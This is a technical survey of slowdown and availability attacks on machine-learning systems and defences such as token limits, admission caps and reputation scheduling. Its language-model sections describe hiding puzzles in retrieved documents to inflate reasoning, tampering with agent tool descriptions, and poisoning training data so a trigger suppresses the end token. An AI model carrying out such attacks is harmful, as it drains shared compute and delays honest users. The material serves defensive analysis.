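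An owner can set the caps high enough for the busiest street the car will drive on, if the computer is fast enough. Doubling all of TrackShield's caps raises the limit from 564 comparisons to 2,256, and the number of steps needed to find the best matching may grow eightfold. If the computer can't finish that work before the deadline, the car needs a faster computer or a rule to slow down when a cap takes effect.

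### A new detector behind old caps

When the owner replaces or retrains the detector, the number of boxes usually changes. On the same driving images, YOLOv5s produced 101 boxes before duplicate removal, YOLOv8s 52 and YOLOv11s 50. The number left for the tracker can differ even more. In the TrackFlood experiments, a cap of ten boxes admitted 95% of the ordinary boxes from the YOLO26 detector but only 42% of those from RT-DETR. An owner who switched from YOLO26 to RT-DETR without changing the cap would lose more than half of the boxes in ordinary traffic.

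The limit of 564 comparisons still holds after such an update because it depends only on the caps. The accuracy figures and the 99th percentile used to set the caps do not carry over to the new detector. The owner has to run it on ordinary video, count the tracks and boxes in each round, and set the caps again. If the new caps are higher, the owner also has to recalculate the limit on comparisons and recheck the deadline. The monitor needs a new baseline too.

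This recalibration needs no labels, but it needs varied video that no attacker has altered. The caps in the timing experiments came from 300 consecutive frames, or ten seconds at 30 frames per second. An attacker who could add false objects to just four of these frames would control the 99th percentile and could raise the caps.

Retraining can also be part of the defence. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) trains detectors on attacked images, focusing especially on the background, where false objects tend to appear. On a small vehicle computer under attack, this raised the speed from 13 to 43 frames per second, or from about 77 to 23 milliseconds per frame. The training doesn't limit what a new attack could do, so the retrained detector would still need caps, and the owner would have to recalibrate them.

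## A language model that can be made to think too long

A language model takes longer when its answer is longer, much as a car's tracker takes longer when an image seems to contain more objects. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses the prompt and everything written so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. It stops when it picks a special end token or reaches the owner's length limit.

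A 4,000-token answer takes 40 times as many steps as a 100-token answer. Each step also gets somewhat slower as the text grows, because the server has to fetch more stored results from memory. Reasoning models write out intermediate work before they answer, so a one-word reply may follow thousands of reasoning tokens, which many services hide from the user.

### How far attackers have stretched answers

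Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, searched for prompts that make a model unlikely to produce the token that ends a response. They tested 13 open models with up to 30 billion parameters and had full access to each. On one of the largest, the average response length rose from 622 to 2,019 tokens, close to the limit of 2,048. The attack weakened when models picked tokens more randomly, and for one model the share of responses that reached the limit fell from 98% to 33%.

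In a second kind of attack, the user is honest, but someone else has tampered with the documents that an application retrieves to answer questions. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, hid unrelated puzzles in such documents. The model works on the puzzle in its hidden reasoning, then usually answers the user's question as well as before. OpenAI's o1 had the largest increase of the nine models, from 160 reasoning tokens to 7,440 (46 times as many), and still answered every question correctly.

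A 2026 revision of the paper added experiments on coding agents, which write and run programs. The attack multiplied reasoning tokens by up to 4.3 for Codex with GPT-5.4, 2.8 for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and 12.7 for OpenCode with Kimi K2.6. The agents' programs still passed all their tests.

Newer models were no more resistant to the attack than older ones. Under attack, Claude 3.7 used 1,710 reasoning tokens and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900. OpenAI's o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used about 3,600. Without an attack, both OpenAI models used about 560 on the same questions.

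In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short, natural-looking puzzles that cause long reasoning. Across ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the answers averaged 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as for ordinary questions. Such multiples depend partly on the length limit the model's owner sets. Gu and colleagues point out in their survey that if an attack always reaches the limit, the multiple is the limit divided by the usual length.

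Filters offer little protection. A combined check of prompts and early output flagged only 1.6% of the ReasoningBomb attacks. Kumar and colleagues tried three prompt-injection detectors on their own attacks, and none flagged them. Having another model rewrite the retrieved documents kept reasoning to at most 1.5 times its normal length, but accuracy fell from 60% to between 40% and 50%.

### What a token limit guarantees

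A limit works without recognising the attack. If a server has started on a request, the time to finish it is at most

$$T\le T_{\text{first}}+L\,s_{\max},$$

where $T_{\text{first}}$ is an upper bound on the time to the first token, $L$ is the token limit and $s_{\max}$ is the longest time that any step can take. With half a second to the first token, 20 milliseconds per step and a limit of 4,000, the answer is complete within 80.5 seconds. At a limit of 32,000, the bound is almost 11 minutes.

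This guarantee has no confidence parameter and holds for every prompt, because the serving software counts the tokens. The count must include hidden reasoning tokens. The owner also needs to limit the length of the prompt, which the model processes before writing anything, and the number of requests sharing the processor, because both affect the two times in the formula.

A measured percentile is a poor substitute for $s_{\max}$. If one step in 10,000 takes longer than 20 milliseconds, a 4,000-token answer has up to a 40% chance of containing such a step, by the union bound.

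For an agent, the formula covers only one call to the model. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that altered the descriptions of an agent's tools and caused it to make chains of calls totalling more than 60,000 tokens. Bounding the time for the whole task also requires limits on the number of calls and on how long each tool may take.

### Waiting behind other people's answers

The formula doesn't include the time a request waits before the server starts on it. Suppose a server handles one request at a time, in order of arrival, and a new request arrives every four seconds. Ordinary answers have 100 tokens and take two seconds, ignoring the time to the first token, so no request waits.

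Now suppose one request in every 100 runs to the 4,000-token limit and takes 80 seconds. The next user arrives four seconds after that request and waits 76 seconds. The user after that waits 74 seconds, and the wait keeps falling by two seconds with each arrival. The table compares this with a lower token limit.

| Maximum-length requests | Ordinary users who wait | Average wait | 99th-percentile wait |
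|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 99 | 0 s | 0 s |
| 1 in 100, limit 1,000 tokens | 8 of 99 | 0.7 s | 16 s |
| 1 in 100, limit 4,000 tokens | 38 of 99 | 15 s | 76 s |

The median wait is zero in every row, so an owner who watches only the median would miss the attack. If more than about 2.6% of requests reach the 4,000-token limit, work arrives faster than the server can finish it and the queue grows without end.

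Random arrivals make waits longer. If $\lambda$ is the arrival rate and $S$ the time one request takes, a standard formula for independent random arrivals gives the average wait as

$$\frac{\lambda\,\mathbb E[S^2]}{2\,(1-\lambda\,\mathbb E[S])}.$$

In the example, this is one second without the attack and 28 seconds with it. A few very long requests have such a large effect because the numerator contains a square.

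Dong and colleagues saw this effect on a rented server running their own copy of a model. With one attacker among ten users, the server processed each normal request as quickly as before, but normal users waited much longer in the queue.

Liu and colleagues simulated a server that gives each request a whole eight-processor machine. When 10% of requests were attacks, the server handled 28.5% fewer ordinary requests per minute with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and 49.8% fewer with a limit of about 32,000. At the higher limit, attacks took 20.7% of the computing time even when they made up only 1% of requests.

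Many real servers generate several answers at once, adding a token to each at every step, so a long answer takes up one slot rather than the whole machine. Gu and colleagues report that on such servers, longer answers alone did less harm than attacks on the scheduler and the shared memory. One such attack made users wait 20 to 280 times as long for their first token.

To bound the wait, an owner has to limit how many requests the server accepts. If at most ten requests can be ahead of a new one, and each takes at most 80 seconds, the new one waits no more than 800 seconds, even if the server handles them one by one. The server must reject requests beyond the limit, so attackers who fill the queue can still shut honest users out.

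### Scheduling by reputation

*PD³F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to keep attackers from taking so many places. It gives each user a separate queue and a reputation score. After each answer, it compares the request's running time, length and hardware use with those of past honest requests. Requests that look like attacks lower their users' scores, and the server chooses the users with the highest scores for the next round.

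A low score also reduces the user's soft length limit. Once an answer passes that limit, the system makes the end token more likely, but the answer may continue up to the server's hard limit.

Zhang and colleagues simulated three published attacks on six open models, typically with ten users sending five requests each. In most cases, honest users got more than four times as many answers per minute as under first come, first served, and more than twice as many as when users took turns. Without an attack, the results were mixed. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model served 0.38 requests per minute instead of 0.63, while the largest Qwen model served 0.98 instead of 0.79.

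These results were measured on particular attacks, and there is no proven limit on how long an honest user might wait. New users start with a full score, so an attacker with many accounts could send one compute-heavy request from each before the penalties take effect.

### The price in accuracy

Hard questions also need long reasoning. The table shows the average length of answers in tokens, including reasoning, from the tests by Liu and colleagues. The mathematics problems come from AIME, an American school competition.

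| Model | Simple factual questions | Competition mathematics | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 48 | 3,325 | 2,688 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| Nemotron-3 | 4,464 | 23,191 | 28,537 |

Limiting DeepSeek-R1 to 4,000 tokens would shorten its average response to an attack by four-fifths, but it would also cut off a typical solution to a competition problem. A limit high enough for such solutions would hardly shorten the responses to attacks. A compromise is easier for GPT-5, because its average response to an attack is three times as long as its average solution.

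A system can stop early when more reasoning seems unnecessary, instead of lowering the limit for everyone. After each paragraph of reasoning, *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) gets a provisional answer from the model and measures the model's confidence in it. If the confidence reaches an upper threshold $\lambda$, the system stops and gives that answer. A lower threshold, which rises as the model uses up its tokens, ends reasoning that isn't making progress.

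The system chooses the upper threshold $\hat\lambda$ on a set $\mathcal V$ of labelled questions, using a relative of conformal risk control. Let $R(\lambda)$ be the probability that the system stops on a new question because of high confidence and gives a wrong answer. The guarantee is

$$\Pr_{\mathcal V}\big[R(\hat\lambda)\le\varepsilon\big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon=10\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, at least 95% of possible calibration sets give a threshold at which the model stops with a confident but wrong answer on no more than 10% of new questions. This error rate is an average over questions and includes mistakes the model would have made even with full reasoning. It excludes wrong answers on questions that run to the token limit, so the total error rate can exceed 10%.

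To allow for sampling error, Wang and colleagues use a correction from Hoeffding's inequality. At $\delta=5\%$, it adds 17 percentage points to the error measured on 50 calibration questions. A 10% target needs at least 150 questions, even if the system makes no mistakes on them.

The proof also assumes that the risk moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. An owner who tries several confidence measures and keeps the most efficient one should divide $\delta$ among the candidates. Wang and colleagues mention this division but did not do it in their experiments.

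The tests used 1,011 AIME problems and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with 40 random splits of 50 calibration questions each. With the correction, the error on the remaining problems stayed below the target, but many splits exceeded it without the correction. When the model could solve three-quarters of the questions, the upper threshold accounted for most of the token savings. When it could solve half or fewer, its confidence never rose high enough to stop many of the runs, and adding the lower threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy.

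The guarantee doesn't cover attacked prompts, because the proof requires new questions to come from the same population as the calibration questions. It also limits only wrong answers, not response time. A puzzle hidden in the prompt might keep the model's confidence between the two thresholds until the model reaches the token limit. If the final answer were correct, the guarantee would still hold, but the user would have waited as long as the limit allows.

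In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), the model completes one answer within a fixed token limit, and the system then uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens to decide whether to submit it. This method controls the average risk of submitting a wrong answer, which is again a marginal guarantee.

### When the provider updates the model

The token-limit formula still applies to a new version, but the owner has to determine both times again, since a larger model usually takes longer per step. Plans based on average answer length can fail even if the time per token stays the same, because the new version may use a different number of tokens. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-5 used more reasoning tokens than o3-mini on murder mysteries (1,030 versus 650) but fewer on puzzles about the location of objects (590 versus 780).

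In the queue example, suppose an update lengthens ordinary answers from 100 tokens to 150. If one request in 100 runs to the 4,000-token limit, 76 of 99 ordinary users wait, up from 38, and the average wait doubles to 30 seconds. If ordinary answers reach 200 tokens, ordinary requests use all the server's time, so the backlog from a single maximum-length request never clears.

Stopping rules also need recalibrating for the new version, because the same confidence score can correspond to a different error rate and the lower threshold depends on how long the model usually reasons. When Wang and colleagues calibrated on short reasoning and tested on long reasoning, the lower threshold no longer reliably controlled the risk of giving up on solvable questions. A scheduler like PD³F also needs new records of honest requests, or it may penalise honest users for the new model's longer answers.

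An update can also introduce an attack. Gu and colleagues describe an experiment in which poisoning less than 1% of the training data produced a model that never generated the end token when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Tests on ordinary traffic can miss this trigger, as they can other hidden triggers, but the token limit would still stop each answer.

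## Promising accuracy and response time together

Cutting a language model's reasoning short saves time but can make its answers less accurate. Many defences that protect accuracy do extra work on inputs that look doubtful, so an attacker can slow the system down by making inputs look doubtful.

### Forcing a certifier to abstain

A system that certifies each prediction as it arrives needs a fallback for those it can't certify, such as running a slower certifier, asking a person or refusing to answer. Cullen and colleagues argue that a missing certificate is the only reliable information an operator can currently act on. But if a missing certificate triggers the fallback, anyone who can make certification fail can trigger the fallback.

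Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, describe the resulting load with a simple formula. If the certifier abstains on a share $a$ of inputs, the average cost per input is

$$c_{\text{total}}=c_{\text{model}}+a\,c_{\text{fallback}}.$$

Suppose an automatic decision takes 5 milliseconds and a human one takes 5 seconds. At $a=5\%$ the average is 255 milliseconds, and at $a=100\%$ it is about 5 seconds, and reviewers have 20 times as much work. In one of the paper's scenarios, an app store scans submissions for malware. An attacker hides a trigger in a popular code library, and every app that uses the library then needs manual review.

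To create such a trigger, Lorenz and colleagues put a small white square on some training pictures of handwritten digits and gave them random labels. These pictures amounted to 1% of the clean training data. The network learned to make low-confidence predictions whenever the square was present, and a certifier needs a clear margin between the top label and the others to approve a picture. For pixel changes of up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the certifier approved 86.6% of ordinary test pictures but only 15.6% of those with the square.

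An attacker who controlled the training did even more damage. For changes of up to 0.05, the square cut the approved share from 94.1% to zero. Accuracy on such pictures still averaged 98.6%, so a test that checked only the labels would have found nothing wrong.

Training the network for provable robustness prevented most abstentions at the 0.05 limit, but the poisoning then produced certified wrong answers instead of delays. The certifier still approved 93.6% of pictures with the square, although networks trained this way labelled only 8.8% of such pictures correctly on average. Two of three existing backdoor defences detected nothing, and the third raised the approved share in the first experiment only from 15.6% to 38.0%.

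An attacker who can choose the input may not need a backdoor to make a system abstain. In the ImageNet comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, ordinary smoothing left 30% of pictures uncertified at radius 0.14, and an attacker could send those. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, and they call for worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain.

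### Sending doubtful pictures to a shared server

In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) studied a system whose fallback is a larger network. A small network on the user's device answers in 1.3 milliseconds and is right about 74% of the time. The larger one, on a shared server, takes 27.4 milliseconds and is right about 91% of the time. The device sends a picture to the server when the small network's probabilities for the two most likely labels differ by less than 0.72, which happens for about 46% of ordinary pictures.

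The attack alters a picture to bring those two probabilities closer together. Changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 sent 99.9% of pictures to the server, and changes of a single step were also enough. Attackers who could see only where each picture went sent 88.5% to the server by trying up to 30 random patterns per picture. An attacker who can choose the picture doesn't need to alter it, because the probability that at least one of eight random pictures goes to the server is $1-0.54^8$, or about 99%.

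The server can process 36.5 pictures a second. With 50 requests a second, ordinary use sends it 23, so it is busy 63% of the time. If half the users attack, it receives

$$50\,(0.5\times0.46+0.5\times1)=36.5$$

pictures a second, which is its full capacity. In simulations, the 99th-percentile delay for honest users rose from 165 milliseconds to 1.74 seconds, although the attackers sent no more requests than before. The attack only doubled the work per request, but the queue turned this into a tenfold delay.

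The proposed defence, Bounded Escalation, limits access to the server without trying to recognise attacks:

- Each user may send an average of 0.69 pictures a second, with bursts of up to five.
- Requests from unauthenticated users, who haven't proved who they are, can enter only while fewer than 32 of the server's 64 places are occupied.
- The server takes waiting requests from authenticated users first.
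- An optional shared cap limits all unauthenticated users together to 14.95 pictures a second, plus a burst of 20.

When the server refuses a picture, the user gets the small network's answer. Gu and colleagues tested the defence with 25 attackers posing as 250 users, each of whom stayed well below the individual limit. The delays below cover only requests the server accepted, but the accuracy figures are estimates for all honest users.

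| Defence | 99th-percentile delay, authenticated | 99th-percentile delay, all honest users | Honest unauthenticated requests refused | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% | 89.7% |
| Priority for authenticated users only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% | 89.7% |
| Bounded Escalation | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% | 89.5% |
| Bounded Escalation with shared cap | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% | 85.5% |

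Without the shared cap, the defence protected authenticated users but hardly reduced the overall delay. Adding the cap reduced that delay to 85 milliseconds but raised refusals of honest unauthenticated requests from 2.8% to 52.1%. Nearly all the lost accuracy falls on unauthenticated users, who send 52% of honest requests, so accuracy for them drops by about eight points.

A shared cap without the other controls did almost as well, with an overall delay of 94 milliseconds and the same share of refusals. The other controls matter when the owner loosens the cap. At 32 pictures a second, the delay for authenticated users was 1.6 seconds with the cap alone and 76 milliseconds with the full defence.

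Under the defence, the server provably accepts at most $20+14.95\,t$ unauthenticated requests in $t$ seconds, or 917 in a minute, however many identities the attackers invent. The proof doesn't guarantee a response time or a minimum level of service for honest users. The reported delays come from a simulated queue with measured processing times and exclude network delay.

### Answers that arrive on time but get worse

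Delay can also reduce accuracy without causing any late answers. In *Denial of Deadline*, Tavori, Sela and colleagues (2026) simulated a driving system in which a small local detector always answers on time. A larger remote detector improves the result if its answer arrives within 250 milliseconds; otherwise, the system discards the answer.

The attackers sent short bursts of valid requests. Between bursts they waited for the remote service to shut down its spare servers, so each burst arrived when the service had little capacity. About 4,000 requests raised the remote detector's 99th-percentile delay from 92 milliseconds to 2 seconds. Tracking quality fell by an average of 7.0 points on a 100-point scale, which removed almost all the benefit of the remote detector.

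The same delays lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 18.7 points, depending on which part of the video they hit. A monitor that counted late final answers would have reported no failures, because the local fallback detector kept returning answers. An owner who promises both speed and accuracy must therefore measure accuracy on the answers users receive, including those from the fallback.

### Deletion requests that trigger retraining

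Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to erase their data, and regulators may extend this to models trained on the data. Retraining without the deleted items removes their influence but takes a long time. Certified removal, a faster method for linear models, corrects the parameters instead. It adds random noise during training so that the corrected model is statistically almost indistinguishable from a retrained one.

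Each correction $\Delta\theta$ leaves a small error. The method keeps an upper bound $\beta$ on the accumulated error and updates it after each deletion:

$$\beta\leftarrow\beta+\gamma\,\|X\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\,\|X\Delta\theta\|.$$

Here $X$ contains the remaining training examples and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the loss function. When $\beta$ exceeds what the noise can hide, the system retrains from scratch. The privacy guarantee always holds, but the time a deletion takes depends on the data.

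Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld exploited this in *Hard to Forget* (2021). They submitted slightly altered training pictures whose removal required large corrections, then asked for their deletion. The table shows how many deletions the system handled between retrainings.

| Task | Honest deletions | Poisoned deletions | Accuracy before deletions, honest and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling 3s from 8s | 132 | 8.15 | 95.4% |
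| Recognising all ten digits | 71.6 | 18.5 | 86.7% |

Earlier work found that full retraining takes about 1,000 times as long as a correction. At that ratio, the average deletion in the first task takes as long as 8.5 corrections for honest users and 110 for attackers, a 13-fold increase. Hiding the training data wouldn't help much, because attackers did about as well with similar data of their own.

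The owner can make the model less sensitive to individual examples. In the first task, increasing the penalty on large parameters tenfold let the system handle 512 poisoned deletions between retrainings, but accuracy fell to about 92%. A method whose running time doesn't depend on the data avoids the attack. For example, in a partition ensemble of 50 models, each deletion requires retraining one model, which takes about the same time for any item as long as the parts stay similar in size.

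The newer method in *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) assumes that attackers don't craft data to mislead its similarity measure, so its guarantee doesn't cover such attacks. Fast deletion wouldn't protect accuracy either. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) points out that even a perfectly retrained model may perform worse with less training data.

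### Adding up the failure probabilities

Let $W$ be the event that an answer is wrong, $L$ that it is late, and $B$ that the model now running is a bad update that passed its release test. Suppose their probabilities are at most $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$. By the union bound,

$$\Pr[\text{none of } W, L, B]\ \ge\ 1-(\delta_1+\delta_2+\delta_3).$$

With limits of 1%, 0.5% and 1% on the probabilities of the three failures, the total risk is at most 2.5%, so the system avoids all three with probability at least 97.5%. *JOVE* (2026), a method for scheduling multi-step language-model tasks, uses the same rule within a single deadline. It divides the permitted risk among the steps, so the chance that any step exceeds its time limit is at most the total permitted risk.

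The proofs for $W$ and $L$ need to cover only good versions, because $B$ already accounts for the others. For a promise about 1,000 requests, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ each count 1,000 times, but $\delta_3$ counts only once if the model doesn't change. If the promise covers a series of updates, $\delta_3$ must be a lifetime error budget.

All three bounds must hold against the same adversary. In the GateDrain simulations, 7.8% of the honest requests that the server accepted took longer than 100 milliseconds without an attack. Suppose the owner adds this 7.8% to a 5% limit on wrong answers under attack, and promises that the remaining 87.2% of accepted honest requests will succeed. During the attack, 94.9% of accepted honest requests were late, so at most 5.1% could have succeeded.

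The bounds must also apply to the version now running. If an update made the small network less confident, so that it sent 73% of pictures to the server instead of 46%, those pictures would fill the server's capacity even without an attacker. Using the same calibration data to select a version and to compute its bounds causes the same problem as reusing a test set. *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) therefore requires either fresh calibration data for the selected version or a guarantee that covers every version that could have been selected.

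The owner must also say what counts as a wrong answer, since a certificate shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. In tests by Zargarbashi and colleagues, ordinary smoothing correctly labelled and certified 56% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.14. If $W$ means any wrong answer under attack, $\delta_1$ could therefore be as high as 44%. It can be far smaller if $W$ means only that the system approved an answer that the attack had changed.

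### Why multiplying is risky

If the three failures were independent, the probability of avoiding them all would be at least $(1-\delta_1)(1-\delta_2)(1-\delta_3)$, slightly higher than the union bound. But defences that trade time for accuracy can make failures mutually exclusive. If the server refuses a doubtful picture, it answers quickly but may be wrong, whereas if it accepts the picture, the answer is more likely to be right but may be late. If 10% of requests get wrong answers and a different 10% get late ones, 80% succeed, but multiplying the two success probabilities would give 81%.

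This difference hardly matters at small probabilities, but multiplying causes a larger error when an owner estimates how often two failures happen together. An owner who multiplies two failure rates of 1% expects both failures in one request out of 10,000, but the true rate could be one in 100 if the same inputs cause both. The GateDrain attack's pixel changes sent nearly every picture to a congested server and also reduced the larger network's accuracy on those pictures from 90.6% to 82.4%.

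Multiplication is valid when the second probability is conditional on the first event. Kalør and Ohtsuki (2025), in *Black-Box Edge AI Model Selection with Conformal Latency and Accuracy Guarantees*, use a joint requirement of this form:

$$\Pr[T>T_{\max}]\le\beta,\qquad \mathbb E[\text{loss}\mid T\le T_{\max}]\le\alpha.$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, an answer is both correct and on time with probability at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1%, that probability is at least 98.01%.

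In Kalør and Ohtsuki's system, a sensor sends a compressed picture over a wireless link to a server, which returns a set of possible labels. Less compression or a larger model can improve accuracy but takes longer. Larger sets are more likely to contain the right label but take longer to send back. Kalør and Ohtsuki use conformal risk control to limit the loss and a separate statistical bound to limit missed deadlines. Their method chooses a combination of compression and model that meets both limits and gives small sets.

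Their guarantee assumes independent inputs from one population, a known wireless-channel model and fixed computation times, and it doesn't allow for an adversary or model updates. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), a thesis on making reliable predictions with less computation, also assumes that calibration and test data are exchangeable and leaves changing populations to future work. No published proof appears to cover accuracy, deadlines and updates against the same adaptive adversary.

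### A worked example with a 100-millisecond deadline

Suppose an image classifier must answer within 100 milliseconds and each pass through its network takes 1 millisecond. The first four rows below apply this assumed speed to the pass counts that Zargarbashi and colleagues published for ImageNet at radius 0.14. The last row is a further calculation, and nobody has measured such a system.

| Method | Passes | Time | Chance of approving a changed answer |
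|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing certificate | 2,000 | 2 s | at most 0.1% for each picture |
| ProxC's quick test alone | 51 | 51 ms | at most 5% on average |
| Quick test with fallback, test approves | 51 | 51 ms | at most about 5% on average, over both fallback rows |
| Quick test with fallback, test rejects | 2,001 | 2 s | – |
| Short smoothing certificate | 99 | 99 ms | at most 0.1% for each picture |

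The full certificate always misses the deadline. The quick test always meets it, but with a weaker, marginal guarantee.

With the fallback, the published average is 829 passes, or 829 milliseconds. About 60% of requests finish in 51 milliseconds and the other 40% take 2 seconds, so 40% miss the deadline even without a queue. An attacker who sends only pictures that the quick test rejects raises the average to about 2,000 passes. Running 20 passes at a time would cut the time for a full certificate to about 100 milliseconds, but each malicious request would then occupy 20 times as much hardware.

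The short certificate in the last row uses 50 noisy copies to choose the label and 49 to certify it. At $\sigma=0.5$, a radius of 0.14 requires at least 41 of the 49 votes, or 84%. The full certificate requires nearly 87% of the vote at radius 0.5, and 55% of pictures passed at that radius. So roughly half of all pictures should pass the short certificate at radius 0.14, which is close to the 56% that pass the quick test, and the short certificate's guarantee is pointwise. The quick test's remaining advantage is that it needs about half as many passes through the model. The short certificate soon fails for larger attacks, because even 49 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.56.

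Suppose the processor is always free and no pass exceeds 1 millisecond, so that $\delta_2=0$, and the release gate has $\delta_3=1\%$. The joint promise is then 94% for the quick test and 98.9% for the short certificate. Both need rechecking after an update. A new network that takes 2 milliseconds per pass would need 102 milliseconds for the quick test, and the owner would also have to recalibrate it.

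These promises count a refusal to approve an answer as a success, so a system that approves nothing would satisfy them. The smoothing argument can also limit how many refusals an attacker can force, if the quick test looks only at the network's highest confidence. With 56% of unaltered pictures approved, the average approval rate under any attack of length 0.14 is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.56)-0.28\big)\approx45\%.$$

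This is the kind of bound that Lorenz and colleagues asked for, but it covers only small changes to pictures from the ordinary population. An attacker who adds a backdoor trigger can exceed the length limit, and one who chooses the pictures can deliberately send only those that the quick test already rejects.
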